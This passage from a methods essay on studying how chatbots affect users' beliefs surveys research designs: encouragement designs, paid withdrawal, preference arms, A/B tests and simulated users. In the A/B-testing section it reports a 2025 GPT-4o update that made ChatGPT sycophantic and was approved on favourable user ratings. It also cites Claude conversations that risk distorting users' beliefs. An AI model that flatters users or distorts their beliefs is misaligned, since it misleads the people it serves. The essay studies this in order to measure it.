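- Without weights: 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.076 SD
- With weights that match real use: 0.019 × 0.30 + 0.981 × 0.02 ≈ 0.025 SD

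The unweighted average is three times too high. Researchers should also report the 0.30 SD for relationships separately.

The sample should cover different kinds of activity as well as different questions. Fifty versions of Wason's number game, for example, would cover only one kind of activity. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) notes that researchers often vary the stimuli but keep the same type of task across an entire literature.

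Extra tasks are easy to add when a chatbot supplies the treatment. Judd and colleagues calculate that if 30 people each respond to 15 stimuli, giving everyone a different set raises the number of stimuli from 15 to 450, usually with a large gain in statistical power. Real prompts are harder to obtain because they contain private details. They also matter much less to participants who didn't write them, since someone who types another person's question about a divorce isn't making a decision about their own marriage. Asking participants to pick questions at random from their own recent chats would avoid that second problem, though many would withhold the most personal ones.

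*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) argues that researchers often need only five to ten stimuli if they choose them carefully to rule out other explanations, and that each stimulus's result matters more than the average. Simonsohn reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have favoured revealing the deliberate cutting to get him help rather than to punish him.

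An average near zero can be just as misleading. In another study that Simonsohn reanalysed, students chose partners from photographs, and a dominant, expansive pose seemed to make no difference to how often they chose Black partners (23% against 22%). But they chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an expansive one.

Simonsohn's approach suits experiments on why chatbots affect people, while estimating total harm requires a sample that represents real use. Either way, researchers should publish the result for every task, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for their 30 economic decisions.

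### Randomizing an offer

Heavy users of AI differ from light users in other ways, and better tasks don't solve that problem. Researchers can rarely make people use a chatbot for months, or keep everyone else away from one. In an encouragement design, they instead randomize who gets a nudge to use it, such as a free subscription or a weekly reminder, and let people decide whether to use it.

Suppose 50% of the people who get an offer use a chatbot, compared with 30% of those who don't, and that the first group ends up 0.04 SD more certain of its opinions. Because chance decided who got the offer, the offer caused both differences. If it affected certainty only by getting more people to use the chatbot, the extra 20% of users account for the whole 0.04 SD:

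effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use = 0.04 / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.2 SD

This estimate is the average effect on the 20% of people who used the chatbot because of the offer. It does not measure the effect on the 30% who would have used it anyway or the 50% who did not use it even when offered it. That is a serious gap in research on harm, because the most dependent users are probably among those who would have used it anyway.

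The design also needs a very large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting the 0.04 SD difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people in each group has to be:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04² = 9,800

If researchers could make everyone in one group use the chatbot and nobody in the other, the groups would differ by 0.2 SD and 392 people per group would be enough. If the difference in use between the groups were only a fifth as large, the study would need 25 times as many people, or 9,800 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 16,600 per group.

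The calculation assumes that the offer affects people only through their use of the AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment that gave some of Alibaba's customer service agents an AI assistant, states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is less safe in studies of beliefs, because an email promoting a chatbot may make people more confident in what AI tells them, even if they don't use it more. If the email alone raised everyone's certainty by 0.01 SD, the calculation would turn that into an error of 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 SD.

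The offer must also not cause anyone to stop using the chatbot. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains the same condition for experiments that try to change a feature of a conversation, such as how rude it is. Suppose an offer leads 25% of people to start using a chatbot, which makes them 0.2 SD more certain, but annoys another 5% so much that they stop using it, which makes them 0.4 SD less certain. The average difference in certainty between people who got the offer and people who didn't is 0.25 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.03 SD. Dividing this by the net increase in use, 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, gives an estimate of 0.15 SD, which is smaller than the effect of using the chatbot in either group.

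Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026) reports an experiment in which each of 759 MBA students had access to an AI tool before two of ten case discussions. Among the 504 students whose two assigned sessions were observed, over 92% of those assigned in each session tried the tool, but only 38% to 67% talked to it for at least ten minutes, the threshold for "qualifying use". Researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing the effect of assignment by the share of assigned students who used the tool. If half of them reach the threshold, counting only that half as users almost doubles the estimate compared with counting everyone who tried the tool. The larger estimate is right only if conversations shorter than ten minutes have no effect.

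Few people may use an AI tool that a study offers them. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a randomized trial in healthcare, only 17.1% of patients offered a chatbot used it. The estimated effects of using the chatbot were about five times the effects of offering it. Use raised diagnostic testing by an estimated 16.1 percentage points. A health service deciding whether to offer the chatbot needs the effect of the offer, while a patient deciding whether to use it would want the effect of use.

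Small studies can gain statistical power by randomizing each person many times. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) did this with 25 students over five weeks. The method works for effects that fade before the person is next randomized, such as how useful a practice session feels, but it works badly for lost skill, because a skill that weakens during a week with AI will still be weak the next week without it.

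### Paying people to stop

In a withdrawal study, researchers pay a random group of a technology's existing users to give it up. In Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, participants deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They became less politically polarized and felt better, but they also knew less about the news. Had the researchers measured only polarization or only knowledge, their choice would have determined whether Facebook appeared to harm or help people's political judgement. Studies of chatbots should likewise measure both what users learn from them and what those users get wrong.

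Zhao and colleagues used this design with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. They asked some to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and others for one day, so that both groups would know they were in a study about giving up AI. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages. People who complied received $80 for 14 days or $5.71 for one day, on top of payment for the surveys.

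Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 SD two weeks after the study period. The p-value for the first result was 0.028, which is above the stricter 0.5% threshold. The larger payment may also have kept people in the study. In the 14-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Adjusting for this difference in completion gave similar estimates. Zhao and colleagues did not measure beliefs, but 81% of the people in the 14-day group who finished complied fully, which shows that researchers can get most regular users to stop for two weeks.

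Researchers could study epistemic harm by adding tests of factual knowledge, confidence and unaided judgement to a withdrawal study, in which people give up AI for two weeks. If unaided judgement improved over that time, this would suggest that AI had been suppressing a skill. If it did not improve, the result would be ambiguous, because people might have lost nothing or might need much longer to recover. A withdrawal study can detect the new false beliefs that people avoid while they are away from AI, but not the ones they already hold, because someone whom a chatbot misled in March will probably still be misled after giving it up in June.

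Stopping AI use also doesn't simply undo the effects of starting. An editor who loses her chatbot may do worse in the first week than if she had never used one, because she has built her routine around it. The result depends, too, on what people turn to instead. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 7.7% of the 14-day group's written comments mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who turns to an unreliable website might get worse information than the chatbot would have given.

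The people most at risk may never take part. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who felt they could not manage without it. Researchers could offer varying amounts and check whether the effects differ for people who demand more, but this would be expensive and the most dependent people might still refuse.

Studies that withdraw AI can also supply a sample of the tasks people want it for. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a four-day study of knowledge workers, participants opened a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a language model and described the situation. This resembles Brunswik's method of interrupting a student during her day, and it captures urges that a chat log would record only if people went on to use the model.

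### Letting some people choose

Experiments that force everyone to talk to an AI include people who would never have done so otherwise. A preference design separates the effect on these people from the effect on willing users. Researchers randomly assign participants to use the AI, to go without it, or to choose for themselves.

Suppose participants rate from 0 to 100 how sure they are that they were right in a quarrel. The results are:

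- Assigned to AI: average 61
- Assigned to no AI: average 55
- Free to choose: half choose AI and average 70, while the other half decline and average 50

The people who chose AI are 20 points surer than those who declined it, but the randomized groups differ by only 6. Splitting each randomized group by what its members would have chosen helps explain why. Half of the group assigned to no AI would have declined it anyway, and such people average 50 without AI. The whole group averages 55, so the other half, who would have chosen AI, must average 60. The group assigned to AI averages 61, and people who would have chosen AI average 70 with it, so those who would have declined it must average 52.

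AI therefore raises certainty by 70 − 60 = 10 points among people who want it and by 52 − 50 = 2 points among those who don't. The other 10 points of the 20-point gap between users and non-users arise because people who choose AI are already surer of themselves. An ordinary experiment would have estimated the effect at 6 points, which is too low for the people who use AI for such quarrels, while a survey of users and non-users would have shown a difference of 20.

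The calculation assumes that people respond the same way whether they chose the AI or the researchers assigned it. This assumption could be wrong if people trust advice more when they have asked for it. The estimates for each type of person are also less precise than the overall average, so the study needs more participants. A cheaper version is to ask everybody what they would choose and then randomize them regardless of their answers, as Conlon and Schwardmann did. But people may not know what they would do at home, and in any study they can choose only among the options that the researchers provide.

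### Experiments inside a real assistant

The most realistic experiment would change an assistant that people already use. Technology companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results.

An A/B test can still miss the harm if it measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first tested the update on a small number of users, looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used the product. Users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. People often enjoy flattery,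 so approval ratings are a poor way to detect it, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the test lacked the right signals for sycophancy.

To measure epistemic harm, a company could give a random 1% of users a less agreeable version of its chatbot for three months. It could then invite users of both versions to answer factual questions, say how sure they are, and look for mistakes in an AI's answer. These people would have been asking their own questions in their usual way, without being paid to chat. Some might dislike the new version and move to a competitor, so the researchers would need to try to survey them too.

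A large enough study could measure rare harms. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 76 of every 100,000 conversations with Claude. Detecting a change that halved this rate would take about 62,000 conversations per version, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance, if each came from a different user. That is impractical for most university teams but easy for a company with millions of users. The company would still need the survey to learn what people came to believe.

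Consent is the most obvious difficulty. People who accept a company's terms of service have not really agreed to an experiment on their beliefs, and the secret Reddit experiment caused outrage when its subjects found out. Telling users exactly what is changing would bring back demand effects, where people change their behaviour to fit what they think the study is testing. A compromise is to recruit a panel of users who agree to occasional unannounced changes and learn the details afterwards. Panel members would be less typical than a random sample of users, but more typical than people who take surveys for a living. A test that makes the AI flatter users less is also easier to defend than one that makes it flatter them more.

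Companies also control access to data and the publication of results. A firm that finds its product makes people overconfident has a reason not to publish the finding, which would create publication bias. Outside researchers could reduce this risk by publicly registering the analysis beforehand, holding a copy of the data, and getting a written promise that they can publish whatever they find. Academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election experiments showed that such partnerships are possible.

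Chatbots may change during an experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version, and warns that people in a control group may use other AI on their own. Akbulut and colleagues checked for outside chatbot use in *Tailored to you*, their long-term study of personalized AI. Accounting for this use did not change which effects of the study's conditions were significant at the 5% level. This is reassuring about their comparison between groups, but it doesn't show what would happen to people who used no other chatbot.

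### Trials, records and simulated users

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the three main ways of studying people's use of AI over time. Controlled trials can establish causes and combine chat logs with tested questionnaires. But they usually last only weeks, people drop out, and participants who know researchers will read their chats may behave differently. Field studies capture natural behaviour on a large scale, but companies own most of the data, users may have disclosed more than they meant to share, and researchers can mistake the effects of outside events for effects of AI.

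The third method is to have a language model play the user. Researchers can then run thousands of conversations that would be dangerous for a real person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such simulations become unrealistic over long periods, may rely on stereotypes, and cannot reveal risks that are missing from the model's training data. Chandra and colleagues' simulation of delusional spiraling avoids some of these problems because its user follows Bayes' theorem exactly, so anyone can inspect the assumptions. But neither kind of simulation can show how many real people would behave this way.

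The methods work best in sequence. Simulations can suggest which chatbot behaviours might be dangerous, field records can show how often they occur, and a trial can test whether reducing them helps. Randomizing a change to a deployed assistant provides both the causal evidence of a trial and the realism of a field study, so whether researchers must choose between the two depends partly on whether they have access to such a system.

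Whichever method they use, researchers need to record when things happened. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. Ten times in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while once a week for ten weeks may be a sign of serious trouble, even though the amount of text could be the same. A study of growing certainty would have the same problem if it counted messages and ignored the time between them.

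Mitchell and colleagues also want software to estimate people's psychological state from what they write, so that people don't have to fill in repeated questionnaires. They caution that someone who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. This is a particular problem for false beliefs, because people rarely state what they take for granted.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Even a well-designed study may not settle a dispute if each side can explain the result away afterwards. Kahneman and Hertwig dealt with this by designing their experiments on the Linda problem together and predicting the results. Researchers who disagree about AI could do the same, agreeing on the population, comparison condition, outcome and length of the study before anyone collects data.

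Predictions are most useful when they are numbers. Suppose a sceptic predicts that three months with an ordinary chatbot will make people 0.05 SD more certain than three months with a less agreeable one, and a more worried colleague predicts 0.20 SD. With 2,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 0.032 SD. A result of 0.08 SD would be over 800 times as likely under the sceptic's prediction as under the colleague's. A result of 0.125 SD would be equally likely under both and would suggest that both were wrong. Without recorded numbers, each could claim to have expected a small positive effect.

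Forecasts from people outside the team are useful too. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed wrongly expected sycophancy to make people's choices more extreme, so the actual result was not obvious. Recorded forecasts also make a null result more informative, because readers can see who expected an effect and how large they thought it would be.

*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a form of adversarial collaboration in which language models argue for rival theories. A program finds where the theories' predictions differ most, the models propose experiments there, and the program registers the predictions before it reveals any results. The data came from a simulation in which one of the theories was known to be true. A real dispute may be harder to settle, since all the theories could be wrong. But looking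 for the experiment on which the theories disagree most would also help human opponents, who might otherwise agree on a test that neither thinks important.

This kind of collaboration takes time and requires opponents who are willing to be proved wrong in public. It also can't fix a weak design, because both sides can agree on a task that doesn't represent real use. The table shows which design addresses each of the main threats to evidence about AI and belief.

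| Threat | Design that addresses it | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers chose unusual tasks | Sample tasks from real use and treat them as a random factor | Access to private conversations |
| One set of chatbot instructions has side effects | Use several versions and report each result | More conditions to write and test |
| Heavy users differ from light users | Randomize an offer to use AI | Thousands of people per group, and no evidence about those the offer doesn't move |
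| Few people are left who have never used AI | Pay current users to stop | Misses beliefs already formed and people who refuse to stop |
| Forced exposure | Let a random group choose | Larger samples, and choice may itself change the response |
| Short sessions, paid participants and demand effects | Randomize changes to a deployed assistant for months | Consent, company control and publication |
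| Harm too rare for a laboratory study | Randomize changes across a very large number of users | Only companies have enough users |
| Harm too dangerous to cause in people | Simulate users | Real people may behave differently |
| Each side reinterprets the result | Adversarial collaboration with recorded forecasts | Slow, and needs willing opponents |
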